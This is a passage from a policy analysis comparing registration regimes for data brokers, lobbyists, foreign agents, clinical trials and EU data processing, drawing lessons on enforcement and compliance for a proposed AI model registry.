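A low fee does not guarantee a complete register. Texas had the most missing brokers in the 2025 comparison, although its $300 fee is a twentieth of California's current fee. Texas's narrower definition of a data broker explains part of the gap, but the chance of a penalty probably matters too, and in Texas only the attorney general can seek one.

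Since August 2026, the registration fee has been a small part of what a Californian broker can save by not registering. A registered broker must also build or buy software to match records every 45 days, and it loses data it could have sold. If those costs came to $100,000 a year, the $79,000 penalty would not be enough to make it register, even if the regulator caught every offender.

The Delete Act also fines data brokers $200 a day for each deletion request they fail to process. Frankfurt Kurnit's *DROP Is Now Live* gives the example of a broker that ignored 345,000 requests for 30 days, which would owe about $2.1 billion. The duty to delete applies to brokers whether or not they have registered, so a firm that avoids registering risks this fine too. California is unlikely ever to collect such a sum, but collecting even a tiny fraction of it would make hiding more expensive than complying.

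California's data broker register has so far grown despite heavier duties on brokers. It had 444 entries in 2021, when a broker paid $400 and had to file little more than its address. It now has over 650, although a broker must pay $6,000 and delete data on request. About 70 of those brokers joined between June and October 2026, long after the January deadline, so many of them were probably late. CalPrivacy has not said why they registered, but during those months it announced several fines and the deletion duty began. This is mild evidence that a regulator can make more use of its register without driving firms away, at least if it also fines those that fail to register.

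Other states are copying parts of California's system. Inside Privacy reports that Connecticut will require data brokers to register starting in January 2027 and will build its own deletion mechanism. Vermont has ordered a study of such a mechanism.

New Jersey's 2026 law sets much larger sums. Annual fees range from $5,000 to $1.5 million, depending on how many people's data a firm sells, and the law also covers businesses that sell their own customers' data to brokers. The fine for not registering is $2,500 a day, or $912,500 a year, so a firm in the top band would pay less in fines over a full year than it would have paid to register, unless the state also collected the unpaid fee. New Jersey will not open its register until spring 2027, and Faegre Drinker cites a news report in which an unnamed senior official said the governor's administration would not enforce the law until the legislature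 had fixed its defects.

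## Registers of lobbyists and foreign agents

People who lobby the US federal government also have to register, currently under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, checks a sample of their filings every year, and *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026) is its nineteenth annual audit. A second register, under the Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938 (FARA), covers people who try to influence American politics for foreign interests. The Justice Department rarely enforced FARA before 2016, then prosecuted several prominent people, and in 2025 restricted criminal charges again. That history gives some evidence of how much registration depends on the threat of punishment.

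### Who counts as a lobbyist

The Lobbying Disclosure Act defines a lobbyist narrowly. The person must work for a paying client and make more than one lobbying contact, meaning a call, message or meeting with a member of Congress, a congressional employee or a senior official in the executive branch. Lobbying, including the research and planning behind each contact, must also take up at least 20 per cent of the time the person spends working for that client over three months.

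The 20 per cent test is easy to stay under. A former official who works 100 hours for a company in a quarter, 25 of them on lobbying, must register. If the company adds 30 hours of unrelated work, the share falls to about 19 per cent (25 ÷ 130) and the official no longer has to register, although the amount of lobbying is the same. The rule on contacts leaves a wider gap. An adviser who tells colleagues whom to call and what to say, but makes no more than one call, does not count as a lobbyist, even if the work is full-time.

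A lobbying firm does not have to register for a client that pays it $3,500 or less a quarter for lobbying, and an organisation with its own lobbyists does not have to register if it expects to spend no more than $16,000 a quarter on lobbying. Firms and organisations above these thresholds file three forms with the Secretary of the Senate and the Clerk of the House of Representatives, who publish them in searchable databases.

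| Form | When | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| LD-1 (registration) | Within 45 days of taking on the work, for each client | The client, and any other organisation that pays over $5,000 a quarter and helps direct the lobbying |
| LD-2 (activity) | Every quarter, for each client | The lobbyists' names, the issues, the houses of Congress and agencies they lobbied, and income or spending to the nearest $10,000 |
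| LD-203 (contributions) | Every six months, even if there are none | Political contributions of $200 or more, and a statement that the lobbyist has obeyed the congressional gift rules |

Lobbyists must also disclose convictions for crimes such as bribery and any senior government or congressional job they held in the previous 20 years. Readers can use the job history to see which lobbyists may be lobbying former colleagues.

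### From a missed filing to a prosecutor

The officials in Congress who run the register cannot punish anyone. If a lobbyist misses a filing, the officials write to ask for it. If they get no adequate answer within 60 days, they refer the case to federal prosecutors at the US Attorney's Office for the District of Columbia. If the lobbyist still has not filed, that office emails, writes or telephones. After another 60 days without a reply, it decides whether to go to court. A civil case can lead to a fine of up to $200,000 for each violation, and a criminal conviction can lead to five years in prison.

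The prosecutor's office received 12,391 referrals for the filing years 2016 to 2025. By December 2025, about 46 per cent had ended with the lobbyist filing the missing report. Many of the rest matter little because they concern the contribution reports of people who have since left the firm. But the quarterly activity reports contain most of the useful information, and GAO's *2024 Lobbying Disclosure* (2025) found that, a year earlier, lobbyists had eventually filed in only about 36 per cent of 3,566 referrals for those reports.

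One full-time coordinator and three part-time paralegals handle the referrals, and prosecutors join when needed. Officials told the GAO that these resources were adequate. The office reported no civil or criminal action against any lobbyist in 2025, although the audit records a rise in "enforcement actions", a term that includes emails and phone calls. Automatic emails, which began in 2025, seem to get quicker replies than letters did.

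This process begins when congressional staff notice that a report is missing. They expect reports only from people who have registered, so they would not notice a missing report from a lobbyist who never registered.

### What the auditors check

For the 2026 audit, the GAO drew a random sample of 101 quarterly reports from the 71,497 that declared at least $5,000 of lobbying. It interviewed the lobbyists and asked for supporting documents. It estimated that lobbyists could document their income or expenses for 94 per cent of reports. For the other main items, such as the issues and the lobbyists' names, the estimates ranged from 80 to 87 per cent.

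A lobbyist's own paperwork can support the entries in a report but is unlikely to reveal omissions. Outside records are better for that, and the auditors used them to check political contributions, criminal convictions and past government jobs. They compared 160 contribution reports with the Federal Election Commission's database and estimated that 7 per cent of all such reports left out at least one contribution. They found no undisclosed convictions among 247 lobbyists. About 22 per cent of quarterly reports, plus or minus nine points, may have failed to properly disclose a lobbyist's past government job.

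Lobbyists corrected nine of the 101 quarterly reports in the GAO's sample after it pointed out possible errors, and amended all 14 contribution reports that had omissions. The audit therefore makes the filings it examines more accurate. It probably has little effect on the rest, since a quarterly report had only about a one in 700 chance of being sampled.

The 94 per cent rate covers only registered lobbyists, as does the previous year's finding that 97 per cent of new registrants filed their first quarterly report. The law that orders the audits does not require the GAO to look for lobbyists who never registered or to check whether registered lobbyists reported all their activity. The GAO states this each year and examines neither question in its audit.

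### Lobbyists who never register

In 1991, under an older law, government auditors looked for unregistered lobbyists and found more than 10,000. They also found that 94 per cent of registered lobbyists had not completed their forms properly, according to the Sunlight Foundation's *What is shadow lobbying?* (2016). Congress replaced that law in 1995 with the present Act, which defined lobbying more clearly.

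*Shadow Lobbyists*, a set of slides from American University, reports on a random sample of 367 people from a commercial directory of lobbyists that had 31,967 entries in 2012. The researchers classed 285 of them as lobbyists. Of these, 136 were registered and active that year, 52 were registered but inactive, and 97, or 34 per cent, were unregistered. Scaled up to the whole directory, that is roughly 8,400 unregistered lobbyists.

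These 97 people did not necessarily break the law. If all of them met the legal definition, the compliance rate among people then at work was about 58 per cent (136 out of 233). If all of them stayed under the 20 per cent threshold or made too few contacts, compliance was perfect and the definition excluded about two in five people. The directory does not show which is closer to the truth. It lists people whom clients can look up, so it probably also omits the most discreet advisers.

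Other research suggests that many people who don't register do much the same work as registered lobbyists. d'Este, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2024) studied former congressional officials who joined lobbying firms without registering. A firm's lobbying revenue rose by 10 to 20 per cent after such a hire, mainly because it won new clients. A registered lobbyist of median skill brings in about as much, which the economists find hard to reconcile with the unregistered hires spending less than a fifth of their time on lobbying. The paper values the unregistered work at $149 million.

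The inference is reasonable but not conclusive. A firm may attract clients by listing a well-connected person who never calls a former colleague, and it may hire such people when it already expects to grow. Revenue is a poor measure of working hours. To show that an individual broke the rule, a prosecutor would need to know how that person's hours for each client were divided between lobbying and other work. The Act does not require even registered lobbyists to keep documents that support their reports.

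The register's totals can therefore mislead. When reported lobbying fees and the number of active lobbyists fell in the early 2010s, a study by the Center for Responsive Politics, which tracks money in politics, attributed much of the fall to lobbyists moving into roles outside the Act, such as "policy advisor". Roll Call's *Lobbying Without a Trace* (2013) reports that people in the trade told the centre that the consequences of being a registered lobbyist deterred disclosure. One of the best-known examples was Tom Daschle, a former Senate leader who advised clients for years before he registered in 2016.

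Of the 95 registered lobbyists who answered the GAO's question, 85 called the quarterly reports very or somewhat easy. When filing is this easy, a firm with nothing to hide will file even if the risk of a fine is close to zero. The firms most likely to stay off the register are those deterred mainly by being on a public list, and they never receive a 60-day reminder letter.

### Foreign agents and the Manafort case

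FARA requires anyone who does political or public relations work in the United States for a foreign principal to register with the Justice Department. A foreign principal can be a government, party, company or individual. Registered agents must report their contracts and the money they receive, and file and label the material they distribute, such as talking points for members of Congress. Deliberately failing to register can bring up to five years in prison and a $250,000 fine.

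The Foreign Agents Registration Act has broad exemptions, which cover private commercial work and much legal representation. A lobbyist for a foreign company can often register under the Lobbying Disclosure Act instead, which requires less disclosure, unless a foreign government or political party is the main beneficiary. Partly for this reason, the number of registered agents fell from a peak of 916 in the 1980s to a little over 400 three decades later, according to the ABA Journal's *Law firms are making sure they comply*. The Justice Department also rarely enforced the Act, bringing seven criminal cases between 1966 and 2015. In 2016 its inspector general criticised it for having no enforcement strategy.

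Paul Manafort, who had managed Donald Trump's presidential campaign, came under investigation for undisclosed work for a pro-Russian party in Ukraine. Prosecutors indicted him in October 2017 for money laundering and failing to register. Holland & Knight's *Foreign Agents Registration Act Registration Increases* reports that new registrations by firms and other principal registrants rose from 69 in 2016 to 102 in 2017, and that filings for the individuals who work for them rose from 549 to 713. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reported 422 active registrants by the time of Manafort's trial in 2018, 35 per cent more than in late 2016.

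A new president had also just taken office, which might have led foreign governments to hire more lobbyists. To separate the two explanations, Kim, Hurst and Siegel (2021), in *High-Profile Enforcement as an Effective Deterrence Mechanism*, compared the foreign agents' register with the ordinary lobbying register, because nobody was prosecuting prominent lobbyists under the ordinary lobbying law. For every filing from 2010 to 2018, they recorded whether the client was new to that register. Up to mid-2017, the share of filings with new clients was between 5 and 10 per cent in both registers. It then rose to about 15 per cent among foreign agents and stayed below 10 per cent among ordinary lobbyists.

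The dates on the forms are stronger evidence. Agents must report when they began working for a client, so the researchers could measure how late each filing was. The average delay was 139 days before July 2017 and 241 days afterwards, peaking at 293 in the first six months. Many of the "new" clients were therefore old clients that firms had not disclosed. The number of clients appearing for the first time also did not jump when the presidency changed hands in 2001 or 2009.

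Some of the rise may still come from clients moving between registers. The researchers counted a client as new if it had not appeared in that register before, so a foreign company whose lobbyists switched from the Lobbying Disclosure Act to FARA would count, even though its lobbying was already on the public record. The study also follows the register for only eighteen months after the case became news.

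Washington lobbyists told Kim and colleagues that the fee was trivial and the forms were straightforward, but that they were reluctant to register because it would publicly link them to unpopular clients. One former lobbyist said firms were less likely to report work for "a terrible country for human rights abuses". The clients who appeared after June 2017 did come from more corrupt countries on average, but only by 2.7 points on a 100-point scale. In the deterrence condition, *S* was mostly reputational, and the Manafort case raised firms' estimate of *p* with a few prosecutions and no new law.

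### The change of policy in 2025

On 5 February 2025 the attorney general, Pam Bondi, told prosecutors to bring criminal charges under FARA only for conduct "similar to more traditional espionage by foreign government actors". The department was to focus on civil enforcement and guidance instead. She also closed the FBI task force whose investigations had led to many of the earlier cases, according to Mayer Brown's *FARA Enforcement in 2025* (2026).

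Danilewitz, Chakravarty and colleagues (2026) found that registrations in 2025 matched or exceeded the previous year's, even though the Justice Department began no significant new prosecutions. Their paper, *The Foreign Agents Registration Act*, is an annual review by lawyers at Saul Ewing. One likely reason registrations held up is that prosecutors have five years to bring charges, so an agent who stopped work at the end of 2025 could still be charged in 2030, under a different president. Law firms have pointed this out to their clients, and a firm that set up a compliance routine after 2017 has little reason to dismantle it.

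The amount agents disclose may have changed more than the number who register. Responsible Statecraft's *Foreign agent disclosures already down more than 30%*, an opinion piece that favours stricter enforcement, reports that filings of lobbying material in the first quarter of 2025 were over 30 per cent below those of a year earlier. That would be a fall in accuracy, which would not show up in a count of registrants. But the article also reports a fall of over 40 per cent since 2022, which implies that filings had already dropped by about a seventh before the policy changed. The Bondi memo came five weeks into the quarter, and agents may also have had less to distribute.

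Criminal enforcement also continued. Prosecutors cited the memo when they dropped the foreign-agent charges against Henry Cuellar, a member of Congress accused of taking bribes to help Azerbaijan. But the rapper Pras Michel was sentenced in November 2025 to 14 years in prison for crimes that included secret lobbying for foreign interests. In May 2026 a jury convicted David Rivera, a former member of Congress who had lobbied for Venezuelan interests without registering, according to Holtzman Vogel's *DOJ Tightens FARA Enforcement*. The Michel and Rivera prosecutions both began before the memo, so the figures for 2025 are a weak test of what would happen if firms believed nobody would be charged.

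The civil route that the memo favours is much weaker. The department can ask a court to order an agent to register, but FARA has no civil fine like the one for ordinary lobbyists. In 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington held in *Attorney General v. Wynn* that the duty to register ends when the agent stops working for the client. An agent there can therefore avoid a civil order, without ever filing publicly, by finishing the job before the government gets to court. A Senate bill would let the attorney general demand registration after the work has ended.

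Some states have gone further than the federal government. Danilewitz and colleagues describe new registration laws in five states for people who act for countries such as China and Russia. In Texas, a violator can owe $10,000 plus everything the foreign client paid, so the penalty grows with the payment, unlike the flat daily fines for data brokers.

Fewer foreign agents may soon have to register with the federal government. In August 2026 the Justice Department said it was considering a final rule that would widen the exemptions that companies and law firms rely on, according to Covington's *DOJ Signals It Will Move Forward with Significant Revisions to FARA Regulations* (2026). If the register shrank because the rule covered fewer agents, an observer who saw only the totals could mistake the change for worse compliance. A month later the department warned the public that unregistered agents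 still risked prosecution. Wiley's *DOJ Reminds Public of Penalties for Unregistered Foreign Agents* (2026) describes the warning as a possible sign of more enforcement.

### Who reads the filings

Anyone can read both registers online, and people outside the Justice Department use them extensively. Schmad (2026), in the Fox News investigation *China’s influence machine*, added up the department's records and put Chinese spending on influence in the United States at nearly $80 million. Responsible Statecraft used the same records to estimate that the ten most active countries spent $205 million in 2016 and $742 million in 2023. The studies of unregistered lobbyists and of the Manafort effect also depended on public filings.

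Congress uses the registers to find gaps in its own laws. In December 2025 the Senate passed two bills that would make ordinary lobbyists disclose any foreign government that helps direct their work, and say whether they are using the exemption from FARA. Members also ask the Justice Department to investigate people who have not registered. Senator Josh Hawley did so in February 2026, according to JD Supra's *Congressional Spotlight on FARA*. These requests can be partisan, and non-profit groups complain that FARA's vague wording makes it easy to use against organisations politicians dislike.

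Publicity is itself a consequence, since the lobbyists Kim and colleagues interviewed clearly feared for their reputations. The same fear is a reason not to register. The confidential AI registry that Hadfield and McKernon's group propose would remove that reason for AI developers.

Official consequences are rarer, and they are usually for bad paperwork. The Department of Justice's *Recent Cases* describes a registered foreign agent, the Federación de Alcades Pedaneo, that did not correct a deficient filing after repeated notices. The department sued, and in October 2023 a federal judge in Pennsylvania entered a default judgment against the group. Officials read a filing, questioned it and obtained a ruling, which is the sequence that Bovens's definition requires, but the ruling concerned whether the group had told the government enough.

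The same was true of Barry Bennett, a consultant whose firm, Avenue Strategies, had registered its work for a foreign government. He secretly ran a second, unregistered company that the same government paid to disparage a regional rival. Prosecutors deferred the charges in return for Bennett and Douglas Watts, who managed the company, agreeing to pay $100,000 and $25,000 respectively and to amend the firm's filings. These were apparently the first publicly announced deferred prosecution agreements under FARA, according to Jenner & Block's *FARA Unit Enters Landmark DPAs to Resolve Lobbyists’ FARA Violations*. FARA would have allowed the campaign if the two men had disclosed it.

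## The registration of clinical trials

Medical researchers began registering their clinical trials in large numbers when they feared that journals would not publish unregistered ones, much as foreign agents in Washington registered in greater numbers when they feared prosecution. A clinical trial tests a treatment on volunteers, usually by comparing people who receive it with people who receive a placebo or an older treatment.

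Doctors base their decisions on the results of many trials, so a treatment looks better than it is if failed trials stay hidden. *Clinical Trial Registration* (De Angelis, Drazen and colleagues, 2004), a joint statement by the editors of leading medical journals, admitted that researchers and journal editors were most enthusiastic about trials in which the new treatment worked. It added that results that threatened someone's financial interests were especially likely to stay unpublished.

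Researchers can also mislead with a trial they do publish. Most trials measure several outcomes, such as deaths, heart attacks and blood pressure, and the researchers may present whichever came out well as the one they had planned to test. This is called outcome switching. Suppose a drug does nothing and a trial measures ten independent outcomes. By the usual statistical standard, each has a 2.5 per cent chance of favouring the drug by chance. The probability that at least one does so is 1 − 0.975^10, or about 22 per cent.

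Registering a trial before the first patient joins lets outsiders detect unpublished results and changed outcomes. The entry shows that the trial exists, so anyone can later ask where the results are. It also states the primary outcome, the one measure the researchers will use to judge the treatment, and when they will measure it (for example, blood pressure at 12 months). Readers can then check whether the published paper reports the same outcome.

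### The journals' rule

A 1997 US law required researchers to register trials of experimental drugs for serious or life-threatening conditions, and the National Library of Medicine opened a public register, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000. In 2004, according to De Angelis and colleagues, registers still held only a small proportion of trials.

In September 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose eleven member journals included *The Lancet*, *JAMA* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, announced that its members would refuse to consider unregistered trials for publication. A trial that began recruiting after 1 July 2005 had to register before its first patient joined, and one already under way had until 13 September 2005. The register had to be free to the public, searchable and run by a non-profit body. Early trials that tested only for toxicity, or for how the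 body absorbs a drug, were exempt.

In *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005*, Zarin, Tse and Ide (2005) of the National Library of Medicine counted the entries on ClinicalTrials.gov before and after the September deadline. The table shows their results.

| | 20 May 2005 | 11 October 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | 13,153 | 22,714 |
| Treatment trials from US federal agencies | 8,688 | 9,796 |
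| Treatment trials from companies | 2,064 | 4,734 |
| Treatment trials from universities, foundations and others | 273 | 4,825 |
| Organisations that had registered a study | 667 | 1,969 |

The number of registered trials rose by 73 per cent in under five months, with a spike in the weeks around the deadline. The 1997 law had not changed, and much of the growth came from trials that it did not cover. Companies' registrations of these trials rose from 77 to 1,348. The steepest rise was among universities and similar bodies, whose researchers need publications for their careers.

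Some of the surge came from trials already under way, so it exaggerates the lasting effect. *Review of the registration of clinical trials in UMIN-CTR* reports that Japan's main register also had a peak around September 2005, but that new entries then stayed below 40 a month for about two and a half years. They did not pick up until mid-2008, although applicants for government health research grants had been required to register their trials since April 2007.

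The rule also made companies' entries more informative. In May 2005, 120 of Merck's 132 entries did not name the drug. The law required companies to fill in that field but did not specify how informative the entry had to be, so they could write a phrase like "investigational drug." That month the editors warned in *Update on Trials Registration* (De Angelis, Drazen and colleagues, 2005) that they would treat uninformative entries as inadequate. By October, only one of Merck's 184 entries was vague.

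Other companies changed less. 21 per cent of GlaxoSmithKline's entries and 11 per cent of Pfizer's were still vague. Companies also left the primary outcome blank in 24 per cent of their new entries. Novartis filled it in for only 8 of 239 trials, whereas Pfizer did so for 221 of 224. An entry without a primary outcome shows that a trial exists but does not protect against outcome switching. Zarin and colleagues concluded that registration alone is a poor sign of compliance.

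Editors' accounts of their own success warrant some caution. Van der Weyden (2007), in *The ICMJE and URM*, wrote that committee journals rarely received unregistered trials any more, but he edited one of those journals and relied on what his fellow editors told him. *Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates* cites a 2009 study in which 28 per cent of the trials in ten of the most influential medical journals were unregistered. Both claims could be true if the specialist journals among the ten enforced registration less strictly than the committee's journals.

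### Results reporting under US law

The journals' rule doesn't oblige anyone to publish a result, but a 2007 US law requires researchers to post a summary of results on the public register. Researchers must register a trial within 21 days of the first patient joining and post the summary within 12 months of the trial's primary completion date, according to *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities*. Foley & Lardner's *Clinical Trial Transparency Enforcement* (2026) explains that the duty to post results applies whether they are good or bad and whether or not the product reaches the market. The law covers only certain trials of drugs, biological products and medical devices. Most of the more than 500,000 studies on the register in July 2024 fell outside it, according to *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and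 results*. Regulators did not finish the detailed rules until 2016.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which enforces the law, found that 29.6 per cent of the trials that were very likely to be covered and past their deadline had posted no results (FDA, 2026). An independent tracking tool puts the share at 21.5 per cent, according to *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities over missing clinical trial* (2026) by TranspariMED, a group that campaigns for full reporting. King & Spalding's *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results to ClinicalTrials.gov* (2026) notes that the FDA did not disclose which years it had examined, so the reason for the difference between the two figures is unclear.

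Far fewer trials report on time. In the study that Guha and colleagues cite, only about 45 per cent of trials kept to the reporting rules. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) examined 6,763 studies linked to new drugs that the FDA approved between 2016 and 2024, and found that results took more than a year on average to appear. That doesn't prove that most sponsors were late, because a few very slow ones can raise the average, and it includes the time the library takes to check results before posting them.

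*Misreporting of Patient-Relevant and Study Design Elements in Anesthesiology Randomized Controlled Trials* cites research showing that some researchers deliberately left finished trials marked as "ongoing" to avoid disclosing results.

The law allows fines of up to $10,000 a day, according to RAPS's *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results*. That is 50 times what California charges data brokers for not registering, but the FDA has never fined anyone under the law. The agency first sends a private warning, called a pre-notice. It sent one to Duchesnay, a drug company, about a trial of a morning-sickness drug in pregnant adolescents, and asked the company to check its records and submit any results that were due. By April 2026 the FDA had sent 232 pre-notices since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021, according to FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*.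 The FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* list of notices showed no penalty for any of the eight. In October the agency sent noncompliance letters to Duchesnay and another company, Addex, as Russo (2026) reported in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data reporting*.

TranspariMED blames the wording of the law for much of this. To prove a violation, FDA staff must go through each trial's files to decide whether the law covers it. When Universities Allied for Essential Medicines, a campaign group founded by students, petitioned the FDA to impose fines, the agency refused, citing its discretion, but agreed to make the pre-notices public, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*.

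On 30 March 2026 the FDA emailed more than 2,200 companies and researchers about over 3,000 trials that seemed to lack results, and asked the recipients to check. TranspariMED, which had suggested the idea, expects hundreds of missing results to appear, because similar reminders worked in Europe. Christopher Morten, a law professor who led the petition, feared that the exercise would be "more symbolic than substantive". Counting how many of these trials post results over the next year will test both predictions.

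The threat of a fine has not been enough in Europe either. Prescrire's *Will clinical trial registries finally contain all results?* (2026) reports that European fines are rare, and that only 21 per cent of public-sector trials that finished in France in 2021 had posted results within three years, against 69 per cent in the private sector. Companies stand to lose more money from a bad result, so concealment is unlikely to explain why public bodies did worse. According to TranspariMED, universities do worse because academics gain nothing for their careers by reporting a treatment that failed.

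The eleven journals' registration requirement achieved more than the threat of a $10,000-a-day fine, partly because of timing. A sponsor must decide whether to register a trial before it knows the result. If it doesn't register, it gives up the chance to publish a success in a leading journal, so even a sponsor that would hide a failure has reason to register. Once the trial has failed, a sponsor that doesn't want to publish loses nothing if a journal refuses the paper. Only the law can then compel it to report the results, and so far no sponsor has been fined.

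The journals' rule still helps the law work, because nobody could count the missing results of trials that never registered.

### Fewer positive results

The best-known evidence that registration changed what researchers reported comes from heart medicine. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, searched for every large trial of a drug or dietary supplement for cardiovascular disease that the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute funded between 1970 and 2012. They chose trials costing over $500,000 a year because researchers nearly always publish trials of that size, so unpublished failures were less likely to distort the comparison. They found 55 trials and recalculated each result in the same way.

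| | Published before 2000 | Published in 2000 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 30 | 25 |
| Registered before publication | 0 | 25 |
| Treatment significantly better on the primary outcome | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |
| No significant difference | 12 | 22 |
| Treatment significantly worse | 1 | 1 |

Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If researchers had been free to choose the main result afterwards, about half of the later trials could have claimed success, much as in the earlier period. This supports the idea that registration removed that choice, although it doesn't show that researchers would have used it.

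The comparison cannot prove that registration caused the fall. No earlier trial had been registered before publication and every later one had, so anything else that changed around 2000 could also have caused it. Kaplan and Irvin ruled out some rival explanations. The share of trials that used a placebo was almost the same in both periods (60 and 64 per cent), so the later treatments were not being tested against stronger alternatives. Companies helped to pay for, or supplied drugs for, 92 per cent of the later trials, which should have made positive results more common.

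Factors other than registration could also explain the drop in positive results. Ordinary heart care improved, which made it harder for a new treatment to add any benefit. The institute also took a direct part in nearly 80 per cent of the later trials, whereas outside researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones. A stricter sponsor might have produced fewer positive results even without a register.

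The primary outcomes also changed. By a rough count from the study's list of trials, 16 of the 30 earlier trials had a primary outcome such as blood pressure, weight or the narrowing of an artery, which a drug can often change without preventing illness. Only four of the later trials did. This does not account for the fall in the share of trials that found a benefit, because among trials that counted deaths or illness, 7 of 14 earlier ones found a benefit, compared with 1 of 21 later ones.

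A more serious problem is that many of the later trials must have begun recruiting before they could register on ClinicalTrials.gov. Eighteen of the 25 had received their first funding before the site opened in 2000. For trials already recruiting, registration cannot have held researchers to a choice made at the outset. It could still have discouraged them from changing the main outcome in the final paper, because they registered before publishing.

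Large trials also often fail to find a benefit. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* reviewed 120 very large trials and found that 33 of them, about 28 per cent, significantly favoured the treatment on the primary outcome. The fall from 57 to 8 per cent may therefore be partly a return to a normal rate, although 8 per cent is low even by that standard. Kaplan and Irvin say that their design does not allow conclusions about cause. Registration probably explains part of the fall, but the study cannot show how much.

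### Outcome switching after registration

Registration does not appear to have ended outcome switching. *Is Mandatory Prospective Trial Registration Working to Prevent Publication of Unregistered Trials* compared register entries with papers published between 2009 and 2013 in five psychiatry journals that had adopted the editors' rule. Of 181 trials that should have been registered, 21 were not, and 61 were registered only after they began. Only 60 were registered in advance with a clear primary outcome. Of those, 17 showed signs of selective reporting, usually a primary outcome that differed from the registered one.

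Some changes have innocent reasons, such as a measurement that proves impractical, and researchers can explain them in the paper. But the journals had promised to check the registry entries, and they still published many trials that broke the journals' rule. Checking takes time, and an editor who turns away an interesting trial may lose it to a rival journal. The rule therefore works best when sponsors expect the journal to check.

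The researchers could find these lapses because anyone can read the entries. Outsiders also do much of the checking on whether sponsors report results. The Bennett Institute's *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, a website run from the University of Oxford, lists overdue trials by sponsor, ranks the sponsors, and adds up the fines the US government could have claimed. The institute started it because the FDA was not publicly tracking compliance. TranspariMED plans to request the list of organisations that received the FDA's emails and name those that still don't report.

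### What a register of AI models would have

Trial registration worked, to the extent it did, because journals could refuse to publish unregistered trials, the entries were public, and outsiders could compare them with the results. An AI register like the one Hadfield and colleagues propose would also have a gatekeeper, since commercial buyers would have to refuse unregistered models. Buyers would have more leverage than journals in one respect, because a developer still wants to sell its model after a test goes badly, whereas a journal has no hold over a researcher who no longer wants to publish.

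Buyers would be less willing than journal editors to enforce registration, though. The editors chose their rule, and because the leading journals acted together, a researcher refused by one could not simply go to another of equal standing. A business that wants the best model gains nothing by checking the register, so it would probably check only if it feared a penalty. The government would then have to enforce the rule against thousands of buyers, when the FDA has struggled to enforce its own against a few thousand sponsors.

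The filings would also be confidential, so outsiders could not do for AI models what the Oxford tracker does for trials. The secrecy is partly for commercial reasons. Drug companies had also worried that competitors would see their research plans. The editors replied that public confidence would make up for the commercial disadvantage. They also accepted a compromise that let companies list unapproved drugs by serial number instead of name. An AI register could similarly publish the names and dates of safety tests while keeping dangerous results confidential.

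A public AI register would let outsiders detect switched tests only if developers filed earlier. By the time a developer registers a model for release, it knows how the model did on each test and can emphasise the favourable results. Under an equivalent of trial registration, the developer would file, before testing starts, the tests it plans to run and the results that would make it delay release.

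AI developers who register plans early may later change them, but trial sponsors may change theirs too, and ClinicalTrials.gov lets sponsors update their entries at any time. Updates are harmless only if readers can still see the original entry, so an AI register that accepted early plans would have to keep every dated version.

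## Registration duties that governments dropped

The registers of data brokers, lobbyists and clinical trials have lasted despite their weaknesses, but governments have largely or entirely dropped two much larger registration duties. The European Union ended one in 2018, and in 2025 the US Treasury cut the other back to fewer than 1 per cent of the companies that officials first expected to file.

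### Notices of data processing in Europe

A 1995 European directive required organisations that processed personal data by computer to notify their national data protection authority before they began. The notice gave the organisation's name and address, the purpose of the processing, the kinds of people and data involved, who would receive the data, any plan to send it outside the Union, and a general description of the security measures. The authority entered the notices in a register that anyone could inspect. It had to examine the processing in advance only if it posed specific risks, so most organisations could start once they had sent the notice.

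Countries could exempt routine processing, but many organisations still had to register. Britain's register held around 400,000 organisations in the mid-2010s. At ten minutes an entry, reading it once would have taken about 40 people a year. The register was probably most useful for raising money, since each organisation paid a fee that funded the regulator's data protection work. Britain still charges a fee and publishes a list of those who pay, but they no longer have to describe their processing. In 2012 the European Commission estimated that notification cost businesses across the Union €130 million a year.

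The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced the directive, took effect on 25 May 2018, according to Ó Fathaigh of the University of Amsterdam. One of its recitals, the introductory paragraphs that set out a law's reasons, explains why EU legislators dropped notification. GDPR.eu's *Recital 89 Elimination of the general reporting requirement* says that notification was a burden and "did not in all cases contribute to improving the protection of personal data". The recital doesn't claim that the notices were useless, and it gives no evidence of how authorities used them. The legislators objected that the duty was indiscriminate, and they wanted procedures that focused on high-risk processing.

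Under the GDPR, organisations must keep their own records of processing and show them to the data protection authority on request, although those with fewer than 250 staff are partly exempt. Before any processing likely to put people at high risk, an organisation must write an impact assessment that describes the processing, the risks and the safeguards. If the assessment shows a high risk that the organisation cannot reduce, the organisation must consult the authority first. The authority normally has eight weeks to give written advice, and it can forbid the processing.

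The authority therefore sees far fewer plans but must make a decision about each one. The weakness is that organisations judge their own risk, as US agencies do when they decide which of their AI uses are "high-impact". A company that decides its safeguards are good enough does not have to contact the authority. If the authority later disagrees, it can still hold the company to account without a register, by fining it up to €10 million or 2 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

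### The American register of company owners

In most US states a person can form a company without revealing who really owns it. Criminals use these shell companies to move money. Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in 2021 to make companies report their "beneficial owners", the people who own at least 25 per cent of a company or exercise substantial control over it. Companies had to give each owner's name, date of birth, address and an identity document number to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury. Only authorised users, mainly government agencies, could search FinCEN's database.

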